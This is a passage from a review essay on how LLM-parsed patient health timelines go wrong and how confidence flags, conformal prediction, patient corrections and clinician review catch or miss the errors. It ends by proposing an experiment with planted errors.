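Oni and colleagues took a different approach and based confidence on how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions. The estimated chance that a decision is wrong is:

*p* = (*e* + 4*π*) / (*n* + 4)

Here *n* is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, *e* is the number they overturned, and *π* is a starting estimate. The result stays close to *π* when there are few reviews and approaches the observed rate as the number of reviews grows.

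A parser could apply the same formula to years inferred from phrases like "last spring". If the starting estimate were 10% and reviewers had overturned 6 of 16 such years, the estimated chance of error would be (6 + 0.4) / 20, or 32%. The parser would then send the next "last spring" to a reviewer even if the model output a confidence of 95%.

The researchers simulated this process with records of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose treatments clinicians had already classified. They aimed to review enough patients that no more than 5% of the whole group still had an uncorrected error.

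| How the software chose patients for review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 82% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62% |
| By clinicians' past corrections | 45% |
| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 30% |

Past corrections worked well because the errors clustered. Changes involving a stem cell transplant made up 9% of all treatment changes but 34% of the errors. A parser's errors may cluster similarly around ages, seasons and relatives. If so, a clinic could learn where to look after reviewing some accounts. But the simulated reviewers always gave the reference answer, and even the best practical method required them to review almost half of the patients.

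### Informal accounts and lower scores

Events drawn from patients' own words may be flagged for review more often than those drawn from professional documents. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, had a model extract information from the files of synthetic insurance claims. Its confidence scores were typically 0.85 to 0.95 for settlement documents and formal letters from medical providers, but 0.65 to 0.80 for phone transcripts and claimants' initial statements.

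At a threshold of 0.85, a clinic would accept most values from the formal documents and send nearly everything from the informal ones to a person. At 0.65, it would flag hardly anything. A threshold chosen for clinicians' letters is unlikely to suit patients' accounts.

The lower scores may well have been justified. Values that scored above 0.85 agreed with expert judgment more than 95% of the time, compared with about 85% for those between 0.70 and 0.85. But two pharmacists reviewed only 20 claims, and a language model had written the informal statements. It is also unclear whether a score of 0.75 means the same thing for a phone transcript as for a letter. If a parser scores some patients lower because of their dialect or spelling, their timelines will have more marks of doubt, whether or not they contain more errors.

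### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one that meets a chosen error limit. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used it for multiple-choice medical questions, and it would work in much the same way for a field with fixed options, such as HealthTale's Designation:

1. People label the right option for a calibration set of events.
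2. For each event, software computes 1 − *p*(right option), which is large when the model gave the right option a low probability.
3. It finds the value *q* that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
4. For a new event, it keeps every option *y* for which 1 − *p*(*y*) ≤ *q*.

If *q* is 0.8, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose the model gives the lupus patient's scan a probability of 0.65 for Test, 0.30 for Procedure and 0.05 for everything else. Test and Procedure both remain, so the event goes to a reviewer. If only Test remained, the software could accept it.

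Across many events, the remaining options will include the right one at least 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* (Kim, Foty and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to extractions from 10,000 clinical visits at 898 practices to keep the expected share of accepted but wrong extractions below a preset limit.

The guarantee depends on new accounts resembling the ones in the calibration set. If a clinic calibrated its parser on fluent, carefully written accounts, the parser could exceed the limit with other patients. The guarantee is also an average, so the parser could meet the limit overall while exceeding it for people who write unusually. Free-text fields are harder still because they have no fixed list of options.

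### When information is missing

Critics of this view point out that models often remain confident when they shouldn't. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 medical exam questions, then replaced the right answer to each with an option saying there wasn't enough information to answer. The table shows how often the models chose that option, and how often they gave a wrong answer with high confidence (around 80% or more) before and after the change.

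| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidently wrong, original questions | Confidently wrong, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 3.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 22.2% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 49.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was fairly well calibrated on the original questions. When the right answer was missing, its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, but it still chose a wrong answer about four times in five. Warning the models that a question might be incomplete had little effect on their confidence.

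This test is somewhat unfair because the researchers removed the right answer but left the question intact, so "insufficient information" wasn't strictly true. Machcha and colleagues instead removed important details from the questions. Human annotators judged that a model should decline to answer 78% of the altered questions they reviewed, but the model declined in only 13% of those cases. Adding an option to decline raised models' uncertainty more than removing the details did. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rarely declined even when the researchers hid the question altogether.

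All three studies tested question answering, in which a model has to pick from a list and usually gets credit for trying. A parser can abstain more easily, because *Unspecified* is an ordinary value and many patients leave out dates. Vera Zúñiga's results suggest that this matters. When "unknown" was one of three normal answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly recorded a missing fact as absent only about 26 times in 1,200 cases. Those notes were synthetic and tidy, so the rate on patients' accounts could be higher. The exam studies are still a reason not to rely on the model's own judgment about when to abstain, especially for fields it can fill with a plausible guess. The link between the prednisone and lupus is one such guess, and a model could record it with high confidence.

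### Events that never get a score

A parser can score only the events it returns. Flags therefore do nothing about omissions, which could outnumber the misparsed events.

Running the model several times can recover some omitted events. If the divorce appears in two of five runs, the software can show it as doubtful instead of dropping it. Kumar's pair of readings suggests another check, in which one prompt fills in the schema and another lists everything that happened in the account. Any item that appears in only one result would go to a reviewer. Neither method helps if the model misses the mother's clot every time.

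### Showing doubt on a timeline

Vagueness in the patient's account and uncertainty in the parser's interpretation should look different on the screen. A vague date is part of the history, so the timeline could show "about 2019", or a bar from 2015 to 2018 for a diagnosis in the patient's late twenties. A person needs to resolve uncertainty in the interpretation, and a specific question such as "Spring 2025 or spring 2026?" helps a clinician more than "72% confident". A printed timeline could list these questions at the bottom.

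Kumar, Oni and colleagues, and Vera Zúñiga did not test whether clinicians notice such marks or act on them. Both Oni and colleagues and Vera Zúñiga used simulated reviewers, which did not tire of the flags. With 100 flags and 24 errors, a real reviewer would find nothing wrong with about three in four flagged events, and might start to dismiss flags without reading them. Some of Pakianathan and colleagues' participants wanted a general warning, but that would not show a reviewer which events to check.

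Flagging some events could also lead a clinician to assume that the software has verified the rest. This would add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the example with 100 flags, 16 of the 900 unflagged events are wrong.

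## The case for letting patients correct the result or answer questions

A nurse who checks the lupus patient's timeline works from the same 41 words as the parser. She can see that "last spring" is ambiguous, but she can't tell which spring the patient meant, what the prednisone was for or which part of the body was scanned. The patient almost certainly knows all of this. People who favour correction therefore want the patient to make the decisive check, either by editing the finished timeline or answering questions about it.

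They also argue that letting the patient correct the result keeps the account her own, since otherwise the parser alone determines how her story is titled and divided. Patients who tested HealthTale wanted to keep ownership of their story, and Smith and colleagues contrast this with medical records, where patients often don't know what clinicians can see or how they read it. *Patient-Centered RAG for Oncology Visit Aid Following the Ottawa Decision Guide* (2025) describes a tool that interviews cancer patients and writes a summary in the first person. The patient can change any of it, including the wording, before the tool uses it to prepare questions for her visit.

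### A timeline tool for journalists

The idea of correcting an automatic timeline came from journalism. *TimeLineCurator* (Fulda, Brehmer and Munzner, 2015) describes a browser tool that turns articles into visual timelines. (Munzner later worked on HealthTale.) TimeLineCurator uses hand-written rules instead of a language model to find patterns that look like dates. It works out relative dates from the article's date, so "yesterday" becomes the day before publication.

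The screen has four panels: the timeline, a list of events, the original text with every recognised date highlighted, and a panel for editing. When the author selects an event in one panel, the software highlights it in the others, so she can go from a point on the timeline to the sentence it came from. She can change a date, turn a single date into a period, rewrite a title, and add or delete events. Edited events appear in a stronger colour, and deleted ones stay in the list, crossed out.

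The rules can't work out a date from some expressions, such as "summer" or "the day after". The software labels these "????" and shows them in a corner, off the timeline, until the author supplies a date. If she never does, the published version omits them. Omitting them is reasonable for a news graphic, but it would remove the mother's clot, the divorce and the scan from the lupus patient's timeline. HealthTale keeps undated events in a separate column.

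One of the researchers tested the extraction on three Wikipedia articles and two news articles, comparing the results with a list of dates compiled by hand. On average, the software got 65% of the dates right, 29% needed an edit or deletion, and it missed 6%. At those rates, someone checking a timeline of 16 dates would find about ten correct, five to edit or delete, and one to add.

Many of the mistakes came from reading each phrase in isolation. The rules split Mozart's stay in Vienna, from late 1767 to December 1768, into two separate dates. They mistook Taylor Swift's album title "1989" for a year. When a historical article gave a date without repeating the year, they often assigned it to the present day. They also tended to miss phrases that depend on another event, such as "six days after the site launched".

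Nobody could publish such a timeline unedited, so Fulda and colleagues designed TimeLineCurator assuming its first output would be a draft. Even a draft that needs editing can save work. Six people with technical backgrounds each made one timeline by filling in a spreadsheet and another with TimeLineCurator. All six strongly preferred TimeLineCurator, and one gave up on the spreadsheet after a few minutes.

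HealthTale's error rate of about 4% is far lower, although it counts whole events instead of dates. Most of its events need no repair, so the timeline no longer needs correction to be usable. The argument for letting patients correct it now rests more on details that only they know. Fulda and colleagues had already made part of this argument, noting that even perfect extraction would leave people to decide which events matter and how to describe them.

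### What patients need in order to make corrections

HealthTale has an editing panel where patients can add events and change the attributes of existing ones. Several early testers found it overwhelming, understandably, since a 16-event timeline with seven fields per event has 112 values to check. The researchers simplified the panel and began showing people example stories before they wrote their own. Later they also changed the instructions to encourage people to include dates, because missing dates on the timeline confused testers. Patients who include dates from the start don't have to add them in the panel. One tester said they much preferred typing freely to going through the panel.

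A patient should be able to change one detail without reopening the whole event. If the lupus patient selects "spring 2026", the software could show her the words "came off it last spring" and let her change the year. The title, start date and link to lupus would stay the same. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) also proposes letting patients make such corrections aloud and then hear the revised sentence, which would help people who struggle to edit text.

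Adding a missing event should be just as easy. The patient could select an unused sentence in her account, such as the one about her mother's clot, or type a new one. If she types one, the software should add it to the account with the date she wrote it, so that the new event has an evidence span like the others.

Clinicians also need to know where each value came from. TimeLineCurator marks an event as edited but doesn't record who edited it, which matters little when a timeline has a single author. A patient's timeline may contain changes by the patient, a relative and a nurse. A record of changes to the lupus timeline might look like this:

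| Event and field | Parser's value | Corrected value | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prednisone, EndDate | Spring 2026 | Spring 2025 | Patient, in answer to a question |
| Scan, Notes | Body part not given | Chest | Patient, editing the event |
| Divorce, StartDate | Unspecified | 2018 | Patient, editing the event |
| Mother's blood clot, Notes | Mother, not patient | Mother, not patient; in the lung | Patient's sister |

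The software should store these corrections separately from the parser's output. Otherwise, if the clinic ran the account through a newer model, "spring 2026" could reappear in the new list without anyone noticing.

A correction can also conflict with another event. If the patient dated her divorce to 2020, prednisone could not have started "after the divorce, maybe 2019". The software could ask her about the conflict, but it shouldn't choose a date for her.

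Patients can make only the corrections that the schema can represent. In HealthTale, a patient who finds her mother's clot listed as her own diagnosis can delete the entry or explain the error in the notes, but she can't reassign the diagnosis to her mother. She also can't change "2019" to "about 2019" in the date field. A correction screen therefore needs a schema that can record the answers patients are likely to give.

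### Asking instead of guessing

Instead of waiting for the patient to find a doubtful value, the software can ask her about it. A question is worth asking when the account doesn't settle a point, the patient probably knows the answer and the answer would change what a clinician reads. Two points in the lupus account fit that description:

- "You wrote that you came off prednisone 'last spring'. Was that spring 2025, spring 2026, or are you not sure?"
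- "You wrote that they never found anything on the scan. Which part of your body did they scan?"

Both questions quote the patient's words and ask about one thing. The prednisone question gives the two plausible readings equal weight and lets her say she doesn't know. The scan question offers no options, because a list of body parts might suggest an answer. By contrast, "You stopped prednisone in spring 2026, correct?" invites her to agree with the parser, and "On what date did you start prednisone?" asks for an exact date when her "maybe 2019" shows she is unsure even of the year.

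Sorin and Klang make similar recommendations for AI interviews. They suggest that the software ask one question at a time, accept approximate dates and follow up when two answers seem to conflict. For example, a patient who answers both "last week" and "this morning" may mean that a symptom began last week and got worse this morning. In another of their examples, a patient has been tired for several months and has slept badly since a shift change three weeks ago. The summary dates the tiredness to the shift change, and the patient corrects it. A clinician who read the uncorrected version might blame the new shift for a symptom that began before it.

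Questions can also recover events the patient left out of her account, which none of the other safeguards can do. Their wording seems to matter. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 224 patients and 20 family doctors in which some of the doctors asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to discuss. Fewer concerns went unaddressed than at earlier visits, and the visits did not take longer. A parser could ask the same question at the end.

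However, models don't always ask when they should. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a test of simulated consultations, includes a case in which the patient was vague about when several symptoms occurred and the model playing the doctor never clarified the timing. In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six actors play patients in 66 cases and measured how much of each case's history checklist the chatbot covered. A small open model covered 72.3% with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, but only a little over half with minimal instructions and no reasoning. The differences between set-ups were largest for past illnesses and family history, where an event like the mother's clot belongs.

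A parser that starts from a written account has an easier task than these chatbots, because it needs to ask only about what the account leaves out. It can also let patients correct the result as well as answer questions. *DiagLink* (2026) describes a system that asks patients follow-up questions, then has them review and amend a summary of their history before it goes to a doctor.

### Trials of AI interviews before appointments

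*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind of interview in a working clinic. The chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients by voice or text before they saw a specialist at one of two hospitals in western China, then wrote a report for the specialist. The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people to use PreA alone, use it with staff help or not use it, and analysed the results for 2,069 of them. Some participants were relatives or other carers answering for the patient.

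| Measure | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Doctor's time reading the report | 0.25 minutes (both PreA groups) | 0.07 minutes |
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 minutes | None |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients or carers (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Usefulness of the report for care, rated by doctors (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

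Doctors saved about 1.1 minutes per patient after accounting for the time they spent reading reports. Patients spent about 2.2 minutes more across the interview and consultation. Help from staff made no significant difference to the main results, which suggests that most participants could manage the interview themselves.

These results support asking patients questions before a visit, but PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments, any of which might have shortened the consultations. Among the 72 doctors who found PreA useful for their decisions, more valued its diagnostic suggestions (63) than its history-taking (56). The control group's reports gave only the patient's age and sex. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that almost any structured report would seem more useful than that.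 He also notes that patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings. He considers the shorter consultations the most reliable of the main results.

Tao and colleagues did not count extraction errors. Their closest measure was an analysis, planned after the trial, that compared PreA's reports with the doctors' notes for 576 patients. The histories substantially agreed in 65.8% of cases and rarely disagreed, but in roughly three in ten cases the doctor's notes contained no history to compare. Agreement is also weak evidence that a report matched what the patient said, since the doctors had read the report just before the consultation. Basu calls for trials that measure how often such a system omits an important finding or includes an unsupported one.

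In a smaller study, the patient's check was part of the interview. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system, with 100 patients before urgent care appointments in Boston. Before AMIE offered possible diagnoses, it summarised what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it. The patient's doctor later received both a summary and the full transcript. A physician also watched every conversation and went over any errors with the patient afterwards, which few clinics could do routinely. Patients and doctors liked the system, but the study had no control group, so it can't show how much the invitation to make corrections contributed.

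The Boston study also gave a reason to ask patients what they want to discuss. According to Sorin and Klang, 114 patients started a conversation with AMIE, and the researchers excluded two of them after concerns about pregnancy or mental health emerged. Both patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart.

### The burden on patients

People with the longest and most complicated histories often have the least energy to check them. Even willing users may not finish. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, only 57.7% of the 866 conversations covered everything the participant had chosen to prepare. The rate was similar for the structured agent and an ordinary chatbot, so the agent's questions were probably not the main reason people stopped.

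A parser can limit the burden by asking only a few questions. PreA's users averaged about nine turns in 3.5 minutes, or 23 seconds per turn. At that pace, the lupus patient's two questions would take less than a minute, although someone who is tired or in pain may need longer. The researchers recruited PreA's users in waiting rooms, where many had time to spare. The software should also produce the timeline before asking anything, so that a patient who stops halfway still has one to bring. Unanswered questions can go to the clinician.

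Sorin and Klang argue that staff should hear about a potentially urgent symptom immediately, without waiting for the patient to finish the interview or approve a summary.

### Unequal ability to edit

Letting patients make corrections could improve the timelines of confident readers and leave everyone else's unchanged. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes P&P Care, a health chatbot developed with patients, carers and community health workers in China, who named correcting the chatbot's errors as one of the main difficulties. In a pilot with 20 patients, 12 preferred speaking to typing. The researchers also made short training videos and tested them in a trial of 2,113 people. The videos improved people's awareness of their health needs, and the gain was twice as large for people aged 40 or over as for younger people (0.76 against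 0.38 points). But the gain was smaller in rural areas than in cities (0.53 against 0.73), so training can narrow the gap between age groups while widening the one between rural and urban patients.

The Boston study can't show how such patients would fare with AMIE because it admitted only people who had English as their primary language, used the clinic's online portal and could chat on a device other than a phone. Spoken corrections, questions in the patient's own language and help from a relative or staff member would make correction more accessible. Sorin and Klang propose that researchers report correction rates by age, preferred language, health literacy and access to devices or help. A low rate in one group could mean that its timelines contained fewer errors or that its members couldn't fix them, so researchers would also need to count the errors that remained.

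### Questions that change the answer

A badly worded question can introduce an error that wasn't in the account. *DocCHA* (2025) describes a diagnostic system whose instructions tell the model to clarify words such as "maybe" and "occasionally" and to encourage more certain statements. More certain answers raise the system's confidence score for the history. A patient who doesn't remember the year may say "2019" just to move on, and her guess will then look more reliable than her original "maybe". Developers can reduce this risk by always accepting "not sure" as an answer, keeping the patient's original wording alongside her answer, and not scoring an answer higher just because it sounds certain.

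It also helps to let patients write first. Sorin and Klang cite an analysis of 302 consultations in which patients gave longer descriptions and mentioned more distinct symptoms after a general opening question than when the doctor asked them to confirm a problem already named. In HealthTale, patients write their whole story before the software shows them anything, so the parser's output can't influence it.

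### When the patient is mistaken

The most difficult objection is that patients can be wrong about their own history. Umashankar and colleagues found that 17% of the breast cancer patients they studied had wrongly reported that their cancer was metastatic. If asked to review a timeline, these patients might only have confirmed the mistake. A patient can also replace a correct date with a wrong one.

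Supporters of correction can accept this and still give the patient the final say on what she meant, although a hospital letter may be better evidence of what happened than her memory. Smith and colleagues suggest using dates from medical records to help patients place events while they write, but they warn that relying on records too heavily would turn the patient's story back into a clinician's document. If the lupus patient dates her diagnosis to 2016 and a letter puts it in 2017, the timeline can show both dates with their sources. The clinician can then ask her about the difference. She may have first been told in 2016 that she probably had lupus, with a specialist confirming it in 2017.

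## Whether patients and clinicians notice the errors

Links, flags and editing tools protect no one unless people use them. If nobody reads the sentence behind the lupus patient's prednisone, her "maybe 2019" stays on the timeline as a firm date. Supporters of these safeguards expect readers to catch a useful share of the errors, while supporters of more accurate extraction expect them to miss most. The number of errors that reach the appointment depends on both the parser and its readers:

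errors left = errors in the parser's output × (1 − share that readers catch and correct)

Smith and colleagues estimated the first quantity for HealthTale, at about 4% of events, but didn't measure the second.

### What HealthTale's patients left unchanged

Patients who tested HealthTale rarely made substantial changes to their timelines. When the parser put events with a stated time in the "Past" column, which is for undated events, patients did not notice the mistakes, or at least did not fix them.

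Smith and colleagues suggest that the output was generally good enough, which would mean that patients checked their timelines and were satisfied. But patients may instead have accepted whatever the parser produced.

A low number of edits doesn't show whether patients noticed the parser's errors, because even a patient who caught every error would have had few to correct. The parser misparsed only 18 events in patient testing, roughly one for every one or two patients. *HealthTale* does not report how many of those 18 the patients corrected, which would be a more useful figure.

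Some patients may also have seen a misplaced event and left it alone. Anything that has already happened is "past" in the ordinary sense, and some participants in the final sessions were still confused about how the "past" column differed from earlier dates on the timeline. Others may have thought an edit wasn't worth the effort, since no appointment depended on the result. One participant liked "letting the AI go through and filter out the text", which sounds more like delegating the work than checking it.

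### Patients who read their own records

Patients find errors in what clinicians write about them. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three American health systems that let them read their visit notes online. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had at some point found a mistake other than a spelling error. Of those, 42.3% considered the worst mistake somewhat or very serious.

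The researchers sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes by type. The largest groups concerned diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%), and medications or allergies (14.0%). One patient's notes recorded lung cancer that the patient had never had. In 23 cases, patients reported that their notes contained someone else's information, an error they are especially well placed to recognise.

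Some patients found omissions too. One had complained of difficulty breathing for more than three months, but the notes never mentioned it and described the breathing as normal. A pianist who had made an appointment for hand pain read that there was none.

The share of patients who found a mistake varied widely:

| Characteristic | Group with the lower share | Group with the higher share |
|---|---|---|
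| Education | High school or less: 12.0% | Master's or doctorate: 25.6% |
| General health | Good or better: 19.9% | Fair or poor: 27.7% |
| Notes read in the past year | One: 9.9% | Four or more: 27.0% |
| Works in health care | No: 19.4% | Yes: 30.9% |

Patients in poor health have longer records, so more errors can occur in them. But the difference by education persisted for serious mistakes after Bell and colleagues adjusted for health and the number of notes read, so patients with less education probably missed more errors.

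The 21.1% is the share of readers who ever found a mistake, not the share of mistakes that readers found. Nobody checked the readers' reports against the facts, and only 21.7% of the people invited answered the survey. Bell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that at least half of electronic records contain an error. If so, many readers missed an error, though some of those errors would have been in parts of the record they never opened. Readers' confidence is little evidence of how many mistakes they catch, since 80.5% felt able to find mistakes whether or not they had ever found one.

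In a smaller British survey, *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, Freise, Neves and colleagues (2021) asked users of a London patient portal about a single visit to their online record. They collected 210 responses, though some users may have answered more than once. In 26 responses (12.4%), the patient had noticed an error that day, such as an X-ray recorded as a CT scan. In 56, the patient had found some information hard to understand, often because of medical terms or the portal's layout.

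A parsed timeline should be easier to check than a doctor's note in some ways, because it is short and the patient wrote the account herself a few minutes earlier. But she may read the timeline less critically, because she already knows the story and can fill in what she meant. Neither survey can show which effect is stronger.

### How much clinicians check

Clinicians who use AI to draft documents say they check most, but not all, of the output. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 health professionals at a large hospital in Romania. The 56 who used such tools at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT, reported checking an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of them had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

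Users who trusted the output more tended to check less of it (rank correlation −0.31). Users who had encountered a serious error checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for the rest. Encountering an error may lead people to check more, but people who check more will also find more errors, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

The 70.3% is the users' own estimate, and it may reflect sensible behaviour. A clinician might read every discharge summary closely and skim a routine letter. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such selective checking from complacency. Even clinicians who read a draft line by line can miss its errors.

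Clinicians' edits provide more direct evidence of what they notice. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians in California. The software had drafted the notes from recorded conversations with patients. The researchers divided the changes into 713 edits, each of which could fall into several categories:

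| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Many of the edits corrected or added facts. In one, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. In another, "cramping" became "cramping at night". Clinicians also removed symptoms patients did not currently have.

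These edits show that clinicians do more than approve drafts, but Guo and colleagues selected only notes that someone had edited and did not count the errors that remained. The low figure for certainty is therefore hard to interpret. The drafts may usually have expressed the right amount of doubt, or clinicians may seldom have noticed when they didn't. If clinicians seldom noticed, they might also miss the error when a parser turns "maybe 2019" into 2019.

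The California clinicians had also been in the conversations the software summarised, so they could check each draft against their own memory. A specialist who receives a new patient's timeline could not do this. The three clinicians who reviewed HealthTale's timelines had little context, and would have had no reason to doubt a plausible but wrong date.

### What clinicians miss

Researchers can measure what share of errors clinicians catch only if they know where the errors are. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one corrected all four, yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

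Whether clinicians notice an error also seems to depend on its type. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in a paediatric emergency department, where a language model drafted discharge documents for 58 children. Clinicians edited 48 of the drafts and removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the record, but they caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

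An unsupported statement adds something new, so a clinician who has just seen the child may wonder where it came from. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to notice because it appears where the reader expects a medical term and often sounds plausible. Many of a parser's errors are more like wrong expansions than unsupported statements. For example, if the lupus patient's list gave her mother's "clot" as "deep vein thrombosis", or her "maybe 2019" as 2019, each entry would look ordinary.

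The clearest measurement of automation bias comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

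| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong after a wrong suggestion. Sánchez cautions that wrong suggestions were far more common than in real systems and that no patient's care depended on the readings, so the experiment shows that the bias exists but not how large it is in practice. Rating a mammogram also takes judgment, whereas a clinician with access to the patient's account can check many events by reading a sentence. That is a reason to expect links to help, if clinicians open them.

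Training clinicians may not solve the problem. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases and could consult a language model. Those offered deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those offered the model's normal advice. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

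Older evidence on speech recognition is more encouraging. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which human review reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

However, those conditions made errors easier to notice. Most of the notes contained a serious error, so reviewers had good reason to keep looking. Speech recognition errors also tend to be words that sound right but make no sense in the sentence, while a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly. O'Kane and colleagues report that in more recent simulations of AI-drafted notes, important errors remained and clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, longer than the average consultation in the trial of the PreA chatbot.

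### Why omissions are harder to spot

An omitted event, such as the mother's clot, is harder to notice than a wrong entry because nothing on the timeline prompts the reader to question it. Stoiacovici and colleagues make the same point about AI-drafted summaries, and recommend checking them against the source instead of reading them for plausibility.

A gap in a timeline can sometimes reveal an omission. If a patient's timeline shows nothing between 2012 and 2019, a clinician might ask what happened in those years. HealthTale's compressed layout makes such gaps easier to miss.

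A list may also discourage clinicians from looking for what it leaves out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors. But if timelines have a similar effect, a clinician who has one might ask fewer open questions and learn less about what the parser omitted.

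Patients know what should be in the timeline, but they are more likely to notice some omissions than others. The pianist noticed the missing hand pain because it was the reason for the visit. The lupus patient would probably notice if her joint pain were left out, but she mentioned her mother's clot only in passing and might not notice if it were left out, or realise that a doctor would want to know about it.

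### When errors become rare

As parsers improve, readers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. A clinician who opens 20 links and finds 20 correct events has little reason to keep opening them. In the Romanian survey, users who trusted the output more checked less of it, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that accuracy causes people to check less.

This effect could cancel some of the benefit of a better parser. Suppose a parser makes 40 errors in 1,000 events and readers catch 60% of them, leaving 16. If a new version makes only 20 errors but readers relax and catch just 20%, 16 errors remain again. These catch rates are invented, and a fall that steep may be unlikely. If a parser made fewer than 16 errors, fewer would remain than in either example, even if nobody checked its output.

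The experiments on clinicians don't show how many errors people would catch if errors occurred at realistic rates. Errors appeared in 4 of 18 drafts in the study of patient messages and in 12 of 40 test images in the mammography experiment, compared with about one in 25 events in HealthTale. Participants who noticed one error had a good chance of finding another if they kept looking, but a clinician reading a 16-event timeline will often have no errors to find.

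### An experiment with planted errors

None of these studies compares links, flags and editing on parsed patient accounts. An experiment could compare them by planting known errors in timelines and measuring how many of those errors people catch with each safeguard.

Researchers would go through real patients' accounts with the patients who wrote them and agree on a correct list of events for each. They would then run several parsers on the accounts and collect the errors, including omissions, along with the parsers' confidence scores. Some of these errors would go into the test timelines. Real errors are important for a fair test of flags because a real parser gives some of its mistakes high confidence. If the researchers made up the errors and flagged them all, the flags would look perfect.

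Each participant would receive one of four versions at random:

| Version | Patients checking their own timeline | Clinicians reading a new patient's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The list of events | The list of events |
| Links | The list, with the patient's sentence beside each event and unused text marked | The same |
| Flags | The list, with low-confidence events marked | The same |
| Editing | The list, with simple editing tools and two questions about unclear points | The list after the patient has corrected it |

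The instructions should not ask anyone to look for errors, because that would make people more careful than they are in ordinary use. Patients would prepare the timeline for an appointment, and clinicians would plan what to ask at the first visit. Afterwards, the researchers would point to each remaining error and ask whether the participant had noticed it and whether it mattered. The answers would distinguish between the two interpretations of HealthTale's result.

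The main outcome would be the share of planted errors that participants corrected or, in the clinicians' case, decided to ask about. The researchers should count omissions separately, because a safeguard could help people catch wrong dates but not missing events. They should also record how long participants took and how often they changed a correct event to a wrong one. Finally, they should compare how often participants caught the unflagged errors in the flags version with how often they caught the same errors in the plain version. If participants caught fewer in the flags version, the flags would be giving false reassurance about the unflagged events.

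Clinics would have good reason to rely on links or editing if either greatly increased the share of errors people caught. The case for more accurate extraction would be much stronger if people missed most errors in every version.

The number of participants depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose readers catch a proportion *p*₁ = 0.35 of errors with the plain list, roughly the rate in the study of patient messages, and the researchers want to detect a rise to *p*₂ = 0.50. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of planted errors needed per version is:

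*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 166

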